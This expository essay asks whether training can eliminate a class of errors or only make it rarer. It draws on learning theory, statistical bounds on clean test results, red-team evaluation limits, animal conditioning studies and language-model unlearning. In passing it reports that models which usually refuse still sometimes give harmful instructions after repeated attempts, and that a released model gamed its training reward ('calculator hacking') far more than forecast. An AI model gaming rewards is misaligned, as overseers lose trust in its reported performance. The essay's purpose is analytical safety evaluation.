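# Whether training can eliminate a class of errors or only make it rarer

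## What it means to eliminate an error

Training makes mistakes rarer. A pigeon that earns grain by pecking a green disc pecks a red one less often with practice, and a neural network (a program that learns from examples) misreads fewer handwritten digits after each round of training. Whether training can also eliminate a particular kind of mistake is a separate question, and the answer depends on the case.

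Suppose a learner makes a certain mistake 1% of the time, and more training lowers the rate to 0.01%. Over a million occasions, it now makes about 100 mistakes instead of 10,000. That is good enough for many purposes, but the mistake has only become rarer. Eliminating it would mean that it could no longer happen, however many occasions there were.

An *error class* is a set of mistakes that share a description, such as "pecking the disc that cancels food". Training *eliminates* the class if, after some point, the learner makes no error of that class on any input it can meet. Training *reduces* the class if the errors become rarer but can still occur. An *error floor* is a value above zero where the error rate stops falling, however long the same kind of training continues.

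### How training changes behaviour

To train an animal by reward, an experimenter waits for the right response, or something close to it, and then gives the animal food. The animal comes to make rewarded responses more often and unrewarded ones less often. The experimenter can't tell the animal the rule, so they can only change how often it makes each response.

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. The training program gives the network an example, compares its output with the desired one, and computes a *loss*, a number that grows as the output gets worse. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and moves on to the next example, often many millions of times.

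A language model is a network that processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The usual formula for the probabilities never gives any token exactly zero. Training can therefore reduce the chance of a bad continuation to one in a billion, but the continuation remains possible unless the program discards unlikely tokens before it draws. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that many queries have a small but non-zero chance of producing behaviour the developer does not want. A model that refuses a request on most attempts can still sometimes give usable harmful instructions after enough attempts.

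### Average error and worst-case error

Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the learner makes an error on input $x$. If the learner always gives the same answer to the same input, $e(x)$ is either 0 or 1. Let $D(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ turns up. Then

$$\text{average error} = \sum_x D(x)\,e(x), \qquad \text{worst-case error} = \max_x e(x).$$

Average error is calculated with a sum over inputs and worst-case error with a maximum, or with an integral and a supremum if there are infinitely many inputs. Training a network lowers its average loss over the examples the developer has collected. Exact learning, a stricter approach, aims for a worst-case error of zero, which requires the learner to handle every input correctly.

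A learner's average error can be close to 0 even when its worst-case error is 1, the maximum. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. The inputs are all strings of $d$ zeros and ones. Under one possible rule, the right answer is always 0. Under the other, it is 1 for the all-zeros string and 0 for every other string. If the second rule is true, a learner that always answers 0 is wrong on one of the $2^d$ inputs. With $d = 100$ and all strings equally likely, its average error is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, but its worst-case error is 1 because it always fails on the all-zeros string.

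More random examples hardly help, since they will almost surely miss the one string that distinguishes the two rules. György and colleagues show that the number of random examples a learner needs to tell the rules apart grows at least in proportion to $2^d$. On the order of $d^2$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, is enough to bring the average error below $1/d$.

Whether the one bad string matters depends on where the inputs come from. If they are random, nobody will ever encounter it, but a blank form might send exactly that string of zeros. György and colleagues point out that the worst-case error equals the highest average error that any distribution of inputs could produce. A worst-case error of zero therefore stays zero when the users or circumstances change, whereas a tiny average error is guaranteed only for the distribution used to calculate it.

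A learner can have a small worst-case error rate without having eliminated its errors. If it makes errors at random 0.1% of the time on every input, its average and worst-case error rates are both 0.1%, and there is no bad input to find and repair.

### Four long-run outcomes

Over a long series of steps, a learner may make no mistakes at all. It may make a finite number of mistakes and then never make another. It may keep making mistakes forever but at longer and longer intervals, so that its error rate tends to zero. Or its error rate may stay above some positive floor. The first two outcomes count as elimination. The third does not, because the mistakes never stop, although it looks much like the first two on a graph of the error rate.

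A mathematical game makes the differences exact. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) starts from a list of candidate "languages", each an infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must output a string from the same language that the adversary has not yet shown. Nobody tells the algorithm whether it was right. It *generates in the limit* if, after some step, all its outputs are correct, which means that it makes only finitely many errors.

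Two candidate languages are enough to show the difference between making no errors and making finitely many. Let one language be the odd numbers, and the other the number 1 together with all the even numbers. The adversary first presents 1. Any reply is wrong for at least one of the two languages, so no algorithm can guarantee zero errors. The next new number the adversary presents identifies the language, and the algorithm can then avoid any further errors.

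Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm generates in the limit for every countable list of candidates, meaning a list that can be numbered first, second, third and so on, even if it never ends. This was surprising because Gold in 1967 and Angluin in 1980 had shown that an algorithm cannot in general work out *which* language the adversary chose, even for quite simple families. Generating is easier than identifying because an algorithm can be right without deciding between the candidates. If the candidates are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", an algorithm that outputs only strings of even length is right in both cases. However, it produces no string of odd length even where such strings are allowed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between validity and breadth, since their algorithm may end up generating from an ever smaller part of the language.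 There is also nothing to indicate when the algorithm has made its last error. For a finite list, they prove that a number of examples fixed in advance is enough to end the errors, but for an infinite list they prove only that a last error exists.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, asked what changes if the algorithm may go on making errors for ever, provided they are rare enough. They use "hallucination" for any wrong output in the game, which is broader than the usual sense of a language model's plausible but false statement. Let $W_t$ be the set of steps, up to step $t$, at which the output was wrong. The algorithm's hallucination rate is at most $\beta$ if

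$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \frac{|W_t|}{t} \le \beta .$$

This means that for any level above $\beta$, the fraction of wrong steps eventually drops below that level and stays there. A rate of zero in this sense still allows infinitely many errors.

Their Theorem 1.1 states that there is a collection of languages for which an algorithm can achieve a hallucination rate of zero, although no algorithm can get by with finitely many errors. The proof uses a tree in which every node has two children. The node at the top holds one string, each node on the second level holds two, each node on the third holds three, and so on. A language consists of all the strings along one endless path down from the top. Once the adversary shows a single string from a node, the algorithm can infer that the node lies on the path and that its remaining strings are safe to output. Trouble comes only when the adversary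 shows the last string of a node. The algorithm then has to guess, and the adversary continues into a child whose branch does not contain the guess. (The algorithm's outputs depend only on what it has seen, so the adversary can work out such a path beforehand.)

Every algorithm therefore makes at least one error per level, without end. But each level takes one more step to use up than the one before, so the first $m$ levels take $1 + 2 + \dots + m = m(m+1)/2$ steps, and the number of errors grows only like the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps against this adversary, the algorithm has made 140 errors, a rate of 1.4%. After 100 million steps, it has made 14,141 errors, about a hundred times as many, but the rate has fallen to about 0.014%, a hundredth of what it was.

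By Theorem 1.2, for every $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1, there is a collection that some algorithm can generate with a hallucination rate of $\beta$ and that no algorithm can generate with a lower one. The construction is again a tree, but each language now takes only some of the strings at a node, and part of that selection is arbitrary. The algorithm can infer the fixed part but not the arbitrary part, because the adversary leaves out whatever the algorithm guesses. Panigrahi and colleagues can set the minimum rate to 1%, 50%, or any other value in that range by changing the size of the arbitrary part.

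No deployed model plays this game, which has a perfect opponent and unlimited time. The collections in both theorems are also uncountable, meaning too large for any numbered list, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result implies that they must be. The theorems show that an error rate tending to zero does not logically imply a last error, and that a floor on the error rate can come from the problem itself, in which case a better algorithm will not lower it.

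### What a clean test can show

A finite record of tests cannot tell these outcomes apart, even when it contains no errors. Suppose the true error rate is $p$ and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value $U$ at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

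If a model makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 trials without an error show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below roughly 0.1%, but they cannot show that it is zero.

The rule comes from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it (for $n$ above 30) to fellow surgeons who were claiming series of endoscopic operations with no deaths. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same limit for software that reads financial documents, and calculates that a 0.1% bound requires about 2,995 error-free cases.

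Evaluations of AI systems are usually too small to rule out rare errors. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a perfect score would show on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 test prompts. No harmful replies in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful replies. A model that gives a harmful reply once in a thousand prompts would still get a perfect score 59% of the time, and one that does so once in ten thousand would get it 95% of the time. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a harmful reply. Evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note, while models in use process billions a day, so a bound of 0.1% still allows a million errors in every billion queries.

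The rule makes test results look better than they are if its assumptions fail. Test prompts often come in families of near-copies. With families of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones under Kaur's correction. The prompts may also differ from what users send. Kaur shows that a test with no errors then places no limit on the error rate in use, unless something links the two distributions.

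Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to close that second gap in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviours. They predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at or above about 0.003% of traffic, the lowest rate they counted as detectable. (By the 3/n rule, a bound at that level requires about 100,000 clean conversations.) Before comparing rates, they added half an event to any category with a count of zero, so no forecast in those comparisons was exactly zero. Their forecast was far too low for one misbehaviour, a way of gaming the training reward that they call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between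 the simulated setting and the real one.

Even a perfect sample bounds only the average error. The learner that always answers 0 would pass any random test of practical size on 100-digit strings, yet its worst-case error would be 1. If there are few possible inputs and the learner always gives the same answer to the same input, a tester can try every input. Otherwise, an argument that the error has been eliminated must be based on how the learner works, or on something around it that makes the error impossible.

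### How the class is drawn

Whether training has eliminated a class of errors can depend on how the class is defined. A learner that makes no errors in a wide class also makes none in any narrower class inside it, but the reverse does not hold. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts a model's failures under three increasingly broad definitions: harmful replies only, those plus replies that fail to refuse, and all of those plus gibberish. A model could have no failures under the first definition and still have many under the third.

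Eliminating a class of errors is easy if the class is defined narrowly enough. For example, developers can train a model until it no longer gets one notorious puzzle wrong. György and colleagues observed in 2025 that newer language models often avoid the reasoning failures people have reported, but that people then keep finding new failures of the same kind. This counts as elimination if the class is "the reported puzzles", but at best as reduction if it is "mistakes in simple deduction".

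Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, measured how long new types of failure keep appearing. They took about 5,000 real sessions in which AI agents wrote code, had a language model describe what went wrong in each failed session, and grouped the descriptions into 538 types of failure. Then they drew sessions at random and tracked the probability that the next one would contain a type of failure not yet seen. This probability started at about 0.15 and fell slowly to below 0.1. Their procedure needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that it was below 0.1.

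These figures depend on how failures are grouped. Li and colleagues stress that their guarantees hold only relative to a definition of "failure" and a definition of "unseen". If failures were grouped into a handful of broad types, new types would soon stop appearing. Li and colleagues construct an artificial case at the other extreme, in which 5% of sessions fail and every failure counts as its own type. The system then keeps failing in 5% of its sessions even though no type of failure ever recurs.

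## Animals that keep making a response that costs them food

*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes animals that learned the right response for a food reward, then drifted into errors that lost them food. These errors grew worse with training, though the lost food ought to have made them among the easier ones to train away. The Brelands ran a business that trained animals for zoos, shop displays and television. Over 14 years they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species with food rewards, and the method mostly worked.

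### Errors that grew with training

For one display, trainers tried to teach a raccoon to put coins into a metal box. The raccoon easily learned to pick up one coin for food. Once the trainers added the box, the raccoon had trouble letting go of the coin. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before finally dropping it in and getting its food. When the trainers then asked for two coins, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing brought no food, yet it got worse over time, and the trainers abandoned the display.

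Pigs had to carry large wooden coins several feet to a "piggy bank", usually four or five coins for one portion of food. At first they did this quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months, pig after pig slowed down. On the way to the bank, a pig would drop its coin, root it (push it along the ground with its snout), toss it in the air and root it again. The trainers suspected that the pigs weren't hungry enough and made them much hungrier, but the rooting grew stronger. In the end a pig took about 10 minutes to move four coins roughly six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day.

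In a third exhibit, a chicken had to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide. Most chickens managed this, but after a few successes about 20% began to grab the capsules, drag them back into the cage and pound them on the floor. They got no food for this, and some did it with more than half of their capsules. These chickens had pecked correctly while the trainers placed the capsules by hand, and the grabbing almost always started when the capsules began to roll down the slide.

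Breland and Breland pointed out that the errors resembled what each species does with food in nature. Pigs root for it, raccoons rub and "wash" it, and chickens pound seed pods and insects. The Brelands called the pattern *instinctive drift*. If an animal has a strong instinctive behaviour close to the trained response, continued training moves it towards the instinctive behaviour, even when this delays or prevents the food. This would explain why hunger made the pigs worse, since hunger strengthens all food-getting behaviour, including rooting. Continued training could also do harm, because each delivery that earned food gave the pig another experience of coins followed by food.

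This report comes from animal trainers and has few counts and no control groups. The pigs and the raccoon usually got food some time after rooting or rubbing, so the food may have accidentally strengthened those movements. Breland and Breland thought this unlikely, because the extra movements took more effort and delayed the food. Accidental reward explains the chickens' behavior less well, because dragging a capsule into the cage never produced food. Properly ruling out accidental reward requires an experiment in which food never follows the error.

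### A peck that cancels the grain

The psychologists Williams and Williams built such an arrangement in 1969. A year earlier, Brown and Jenkins had lit a small disc, called a key, on the wall of a pigeon's chamber and then delivered grain whatever the pigeon did. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) reports that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the lit key at some point in 160 trials, and most made their first peck between trials 20 and 40. Psychologists call this kind of learning *Pavlovian*, meaning that the animal comes to respond to a signal because food follows it, whether or not the response has any effect. In *instrumental* learning, the animal responds because of what the response brings about.

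Williams and Williams kept the light and the grain but added a penalty for pecking. The key lit up for six seconds and grain followed, but a peck at the key turned off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial. A pigeon that never pecked would have received all the grain. Psychologists call this *omission training*, or "negative automaintenance" when the response is pecking a lit key.

Ten pigeons faced this rule from the beginning. All ten started to peck, and nine kept pecking. Other birds had first earned grain by pecking. When they were switched to the omission rule, their rate of pecking fell only slightly, and they continued for over 1,000 trials. The birds generally pecked less under the omission rule than when pecking was harmless, but they still missed a good deal of food because of it. Only one pigeon, P19, collected more than 90% of the available grain.

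The grain could not have rewarded the pecks, because a peck always cancelled it. But a peck also turned off the key light, which normally went off just as food arrived, so the darkening may have become a small reward. Schwartz tested this in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking* by leaving the key lit after a peck but withholding the grain as before. His pigeons still pecked on 50% to 66% of trials.

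A better explanation is that trials on which the bird does not peck end in grain, so each one strengthens the link between light and food. If omission training stopped a pigeon from pecking altogether, grain would follow every light, which is the same arrangement that led Brown and Jenkins's pigeons to start pecking.

### What the penalty does change

In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams showed that pigeons detect the penalty and peck less because of it, but don't stop pecking. Each of their eight pigeons saw a red key on some trials and a white key on others. A peck at the red key cancelled the grain. A peck at the white key had no effect, and the experimenters delivered grain on white trials only as often as the bird was earning it on red trials. The two colours therefore signalled food equally often and differed only in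 the penalty. All eight pigeons pecked substantially more at the white key, and they preferred it when both keys lit up together. After the experimenters swapped the colours, the birds' behaviour shifted too.

Pigeons may keep pecking partly because they have more than one kind of peck. In a second study, *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, Schwartz and Williams (1972) measured how long each peck lasted. Under omission training, almost all pecks were shorter than 20 milliseconds. When pigeons had to peck to earn food, their pecks generally lasted two to five times as long. Rewarding one kind of peck rather than the other changed the frequency of long pecks but not of short ones. Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks belong to the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and that food strengthens them directly, whereas long pecks depend on their consequences.

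If so, withholding grain can suppress the long pecks but have little effect on the short ones, and calling both movements "a key peck" hides that difference. The two studies don't fit together perfectly, though. Nearly all pecks under omission training are short, yet the penalty made the birds peck less at the red key, so it must have some effect on short pecks.

An experiment with squirrel monkeys by Gamzu and Schwam fits the idea that the error is a movement the animal normally uses to feed. Pressing a key is nothing like the way a squirrel monkey eats. Of four monkeys under the omission rule, only one kept pressing even though it lost food by doing so, and only in the early sessions. The monkeys still turned towards the key and sometimes approached it without touching it.

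### The later study that found little persistence

Nearly four decades after the original experiment, Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, got a very different result with 12 pigeons. Before omission training, some birds had 14 to 16 sessions in which pecking was harmless, some had 168 to 237 such sessions, and others had 4 to 10 sessions in which pecking earned food. All then spent 17 to 27 sessions under the omission rule. Pecking nearly disappeared in every condition, falling to an average of 1.3 pecks per minute. In a model fitted to the records, the final rate was close to the *operant level*, the rate at which a pigeon pecks a key without being trained to.

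This result seriously weakens the claim that pigeons in general cannot stop, because the penalty reduced pecking even after hundreds of sessions in which pecking was harmless. The birds still pecked, so it does not show elimination in the strict sense. At 1.3 pecks per minute, spread evenly, they would peck during about one of every eight six-second lights. But if untrained pigeons peck nearly as often, the remaining pecks may have little to do with the light's connection to food, and the error that Williams and Williams described may have largely disappeared.

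Sanabria and colleagues kept the key lit for a fixed time whatever the bird did, whereas in the 1969 experiment a peck turned it off. This procedural difference cannot be the whole explanation, because Schwartz also left the light on and his pigeons pecked on at least half of the trials. Both groups were small, and the birds may also have differed.

### A model with two systems and one choice

Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, explored whether the birds differed from one another, using a computer model they had built to explain a similar split among rats. When a lever signals food, some rats approach and handle the lever ("sign-trackers"), while others go to where the food will arrive ("goal-trackers"). The model contains two learning systems, and a single number sets how much each contributes to the animal's choice.

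The first system plans. It learns what each action leads to and calculates $Q(a)$, the amount of food to expect after action $a$ if the animal then acts as well as it can. It then compares each action with the best one available:

$$A(a) = Q(a) - \max_b Q(b).$$

The best action therefore gets 0, and every worse action gets a negative number.

The second system attaches a value $V$ to objects, such as the key light or the feeder, and keeps no record of what each action leads to. If food follows the light, the light's value rises, and if food fails to come, it falls. In a simplified form that leaves out the model's discount for delay, the update is

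$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V),$$

where $r$ is 1 if food came and 0 if it did not, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

The model then adds the two results together, using a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}(a) = (1 - w)\,A(a) + w\,V(\text{object that } a \text{ is aimed at}).$$

The second term adds nothing to the score for holding back. Lesaint and colleagues based this choice on experiments suggesting that animals and people are biased towards acting rather than holding back. Finally, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, so the action with the higher score is more likely but not certain.

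Suppose that a pigeon is standing in front of the lit key, that one portion of grain is worth 1, and that the light has acquired a value of 0.5. If the pigeon holds back, the grain comes, so $Q$ is 1. If it pecks, there is no grain, so $Q$ is 0. The planning system therefore gives holding back an $A$ of 0 and pecking an $A$ of −1, which is the correct ranking. Lesaint and colleagues used a weight of 0.9 for the persistent peckers and 0.2 for the birds that stopped:

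| | Score for pecking | Score for holding back | More likely action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 0.9$ | $0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.35$ | 0 | Peck |
| $w = 0.2$ | $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 0.5 = -0.70$ | 0 | Hold back |

Both birds have learned the same facts about the key, and both planning systems give the right answer. The first bird pecks anyway, because its planning system contributes only a tenth of the bird's score.

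More training does not stop the first bird from pecking. Pecking has the higher score whenever $wV$ is greater than $1 - w$. For a weight of 0.9, this happens when the light's value is above about 0.11. A run of unrewarded pecks can lower the value to, say, 0.10, which makes the bird slightly more likely to hold back. But when it holds back, the grain arrives, and with a step size of 0.2 the light's value rises from 0.10 to 0.28, so pecking has the higher score again. For the second bird, pecking would have the higher score only if the light's value were above 4. That value can never exceed 1, the value of the grain, so this bird pecks only when the final random step happens to pick the worse action.

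In the full simulation, birds with the high weight kept losing almost half of the 50 rewards available in each session. Birds with the low weight stopped after a few exploratory pecks. The same arithmetic can also fit the red and white keys. If the white key also had a value of 0.5, a harmless peck at it would score 0.45 instead of 0.35, so a bird would peck it somewhat more often but still peck the red key often.

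Williams and Williams had also found a way to let the pigeons keep pecking while losing much less food. They lit a second key, and pecks at it had no effect on the grain. The pigeons mostly pecked this harmless key. When the experimenters swapped the two keys' roles without signaling the change, the birds soon switched to the other key. The model reproduces this because food always follows a peck at the harmless key, so that key's value rises above the other's.

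The model shows that one mechanism could have produced both the 1969 and the 2006 results, but not that it did. Lesaint and colleagues chose the weights by hand to match the general shape of the data, and they accept that the different procedures may also have contributed. The pigeon experiments also do not show that the birds plan, because a simpler system that learned the value of each action from experience would eventually arrive at the same rankings, and the simulated conflict would look much the same. The model's prediction about the feeder would be a better test. In the model, the feeder loses value because the bird can see it between trials, when no food is coming. Hiding the feeder behind a door during those intervals should make the feeder more attractive while the key is lit, and the pigeon should peck the key less.

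### Chimpanzees and the larger pile of sweets

Holding back from pecking a key may be hard for a pigeon simply because it requires doing nothing. *Responses to quantity* (Boysen and Berntson, 1995) reports a similar conflict in a task where the animal always had to act. A chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes holding different numbers of sweets, between one and six. A second chimpanzee got the sweets in that dish and the first got those in the other, so the first had to point to the smaller pile to get more sweets.

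Neither of the two chimpanzees learned to consistently avoid the response that lost them food. Both were experienced laboratory animals, and one, Sheba, could already use the numerals from 0 to 8. Boysen (1993), in *Counting in Chimpanzees*, reports that Sheba did no better than chance in eight sessions with one sweet against two. The experimenters then increased the difference to make it easier to see and more worth learning, but she did not improve in eight sessions with one against four or eight more with one against six. When the animals exchanged roles, the other chimpanzee, Sarah, did no better.

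Later work shows that this was not an absolute limit. Murray, Kralik and Wise (2005), in *Learning to inhibit prepotent responses*, gave six rhesus monkeys a choice between one and four pieces of peanut, under the same reversed rule but without a partner. In the first session the monkeys chose the smaller amount only 11% of the time. Their errors soon fell to about 50% and stayed there for 120 trials in the quickest monkeys and 1,160 in the slowest, before falling again to about 10%. On average the monkeys needed 1,087 trials to reach 90% correct over five days. The chimpanzees in the early studies had only a few hundred trials, so an experimenter who stopped at that point could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the errors would never fall further.

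Some chimpanzees can learn it too. In *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task* (2006), Vlamings, Uher and Call tested four chimpanzees over 30 sessions, with a mixture of visible and covered food. In the last ten sessions, with one raisin against four in plain view, Sandra chose the smaller amount every time and Dorien did so 90% of the time. Frodo was near chance, and Jahaga chose the smaller amount only 25% of the time. Sandra's perfect score covers 40 trials and, by the calculation behind the 3/n rule, is still compatible with an error rate of about 7%.

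Boysen got a much faster change by replacing the sweets in the dishes with cards bearing numerals. If Sheba pointed to the 1, she received the number of sweets shown on the other card. She chose correctly from the first trial, and in the first three sessions she was right on 8, 9 and 10 trials out of 12. Because the 1 had always been the correct answer, Sheba might only have learned to point to it. Boysen therefore tested her with pairs drawn from all the numerals she knew, and Sheba still reliably chose the smaller one. A further study, *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Boysen, Berntson and colleagues, 1996), found the same immediate improvement in every animal tested.

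Boysen and Berntson concluded that the sight of the sweets had interfered with performance, and that a symbol let the chimpanzee choose without that interference. On the fourth day Boysen put real sweets in the dishes again, and Sheba chose correctly on 2 of 12 trials. She improved again with numerals on the next two days, then scored 2 out of 12 on each of two more days with sweets. These scores support Boysen and Berntson's conclusion, because a general failure to understand the rule would not produce this pattern.

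Replacing the sweets with numerals immediately reduced Sheba's errors, which 24 sessions of training had not done, but it did not eliminate them. Over the nine days, she chose wrongly on 26% of the trials with numerals and 83% of those with sweets. The monkeys that Murray and colleagues trained on visible food took far longer to improve but ended with an error rate of about 10%.

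## Trained-away responses that come back

Many pigeons kept pecking despite omission training. Other procedures reduce an unwanted response to zero, but it can return later. Psychologists have studied this most closely in *extinction*, the decline of a learned response when the reward or signalled event no longer follows. Suppose a rat has felt a shock after a tone several times and now freezes whenever it hears the tone. If the experimenter keeps playing the tone without the shock, the rat freezes less and less until it stops freezing altogether. Unlike omission training, which kept pairing the light with grain, extinction never pairs the tone with the shock, so nothing in the procedure sustains the fear.

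Once the shocks have stopped, freezing at the tone is an error. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews the evidence that the original learning survives extinction, even when training appears to have eliminated the freezing by the last session.

### Four ways a response returns

Sometimes the response returns simply because time has passed, an effect Pavlov described in 1927 and called *spontaneous recovery*. In Bouton's laboratory, the response on the first test after a delay could be as strong as at the end of the original training, but it was usually weaker on the second test.

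A change of place can also bring the fear back, an effect psychologists call *renewal*. Typically, the experimenter teaches the fear in one chamber, extinguishes it in another that looks and smells different, and then plays the tone in the first chamber again, where the fear returns. It also returns, less strongly, in a third chamber where the rat has had neither shocks nor extinction, so leaving the place of extinction is enough to bring some of it back.

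In *reinstatement*, the animal receives the shock again without the tone, and its fear of the tone returns. Bouton saw this only when he gave the new shocks in the chamber where he later tested the tone.

Finally, if tone and shock are paired again, the animal may relearn the response faster than it first learned it. Rabbits that had learned to blink at a signal, and had then lost the response, relearned it significantly faster than rabbits new to the signal learned it. But after many extinction trials, rats can relearn a fear more slowly than they first learned it, even when other tests show that the original learning is intact.

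More extinction of the same kind does not reliably prevent renewal. In one experiment that Bouton describes, rats had eight trials with shock and then 84 without. Their fear was gone after about 20 trials without shock, but it still returned when they were put back in the original chamber after all 84. Other laboratories found renewal after more than 160 extinction trials, and at least as much after 100 trials as after 20. Rewarded responses also return. Rats that had pressed a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine then had 20 sessions without the drug in a different chamber. When they were put back in the original chamber, they pressed about as often as they had at the start of extinction.

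### Bouton and King's experiment

*Experimental Renewal in Human Participants*, by Nelson, Sanjuan and colleagues, describes the classic demonstration of renewal, which Bouton and King published in 1983. Rats in chamber A received shocks after a tone until the tone reliably made them stop what they were doing, which was the measure of fear. One group then underwent extinction, hearing the tone without shock, in A. A second group did so in B, a chamber the rats knew equally well, and a third had no extinction. Finally, all the rats heard the tone in A.

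| Extinction | Fear of the tone when tested in A |
|---|---|
| In A | Very little |
| In B | A great deal |
| None | A great deal |

During extinction, the first two groups had been indistinguishable. On the first test trial, the rats that had lost their fear in B were as afraid as those that had never undergone extinction.

Fear of chamber A itself, added to a small remaining fear of the tone, probably does not explain this result. The rats showed no measurable fear of A at the time of the test. Their fear also had not dropped when the tone was moved from A to B at the start of extinction, though it should have if A had been contributing to it.

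B could instead have become a safety signal that hid the rats' fear of the tone without reducing it. Bouton and King tested this with a light that the rats had also learned to fear. After extinguishing the fear of the tone, they showed all three groups the light in B without shock. If B had signalled safety to the rats that lost their fear of the tone there, those rats should have lost their fear of the light sooner than the others, but all three groups lost it at the same rate.

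*Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning* (Charles, Moriarty and colleagues, 2025) found renewal in nearly every animal. Extinction in chamber B began one day after the shocks for 16 rats and 27 days after for another 16. On the first test trial, all 16 rats in the one-day group and 14 in the 27-day group froze more in chamber A than in B. By the fourth trial, freezing no longer differed reliably between the chambers. Charles and colleagues also note that later work has not supported an early suggestion that extinction within minutes of the shocks might erase the fear. Researchers now generally accept that the effects of such early extinction are less lasting than those of extinction a day later.

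### A second memory beside the first

Bouton argues that extinction teaches the animal something new and leaves the old learning in place. The tone then has two meanings, "shock follows" and "no shock follows", and the surroundings determine which one the animal retrieves. Bouton compares the tone to the word "Fire!", which people take differently in a cinema and at a shooting range. The second meaning depends much more on the surroundings than the first does, so a change of surroundings tends to favour the original response.

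"Surroundings" here includes whether the animal is drugged or sober, as well as the room it is in. *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction* (Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues, 2006) describes rats that lost a fear while on a tranquilliser and showed it again when sober. Bouton treats the passage of time as another change of surroundings, which would make spontaneous recovery a form of renewal.

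If the response returns because the animal fails to retrieve what it learned in extinction, a reminder of extinction should weaken the response. Brooks and Bouton presented a brief cue at intervals during extinction and again just before the final test. The cue reduced both spontaneous recovery and renewal, which supports the idea that they have a common cause.

The account also predicts that a less thorough procedure could have a more lasting effect. During ordinary extinction, an animal never gets food after the signal, so when food returns, it reminds the animal of the original training. Bouton's group therefore let food follow the signal on about one in eight trials during extinction. These animals still responded more at the end of extinction than animals given the ordinary procedure, but their responding came back more slowly when regular pairings resumed.

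Some of what an animal learns in extinction seems to carry over to other places. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues conclude this from the 1983 experiment, reporting that renewed responding does not reach the level of animals that never had extinction. The animal may treat the two chambers as somewhat alike, or part of what it learns may not depend on place. Nelson and colleagues describe the two groups as equally afraid, which seems to conflict with this report, but they are describing the first test trial. Both reports could be right if the renewed fear then faded faster than fear that had never undergone extinction.

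The evidence therefore does not rule out that extinction erases some of the first memory. Bouton, Maren and McNally (2020), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning*, conclude that extinction does not depend *substantially* on erasing the original learning. *Context-Dependent Encoding of Fear and Extinction Memories in a Large-Scale Network Model* simulates part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, and treats extinction as mainly new learning with a little unlearning. When the simulated context changes, activity switches abruptly from "extinction" neurons to "fear" neurons. This shows that this arrangement could produce renewal, but not that a rat's brain works this way.

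In either case, extinction in B does not eliminate the error in the strict sense, because the rat can still hear the tone in A, and it freezes when it does.

### How developers make a language model forget

Developers sometimes want a trained language model to lose something it has learned, such as private details about a person or knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Training a new model without the material is usually far too expensive. *Unlearning* is a cheaper alternative, in which developers train the existing model further so that it stops producing the material.

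Most methods use a *forget set*, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a *retain set*, which contains examples of what it should keep. A simple method adjusts the weights to minimise

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}},$$

where each term on the right is the model's ordinary loss on that set. The minus sign reverses normal training on the forget set, so each step makes the unwanted text less probable. The second term protects everything else, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. Without it, the model's general abilities tend to collapse.

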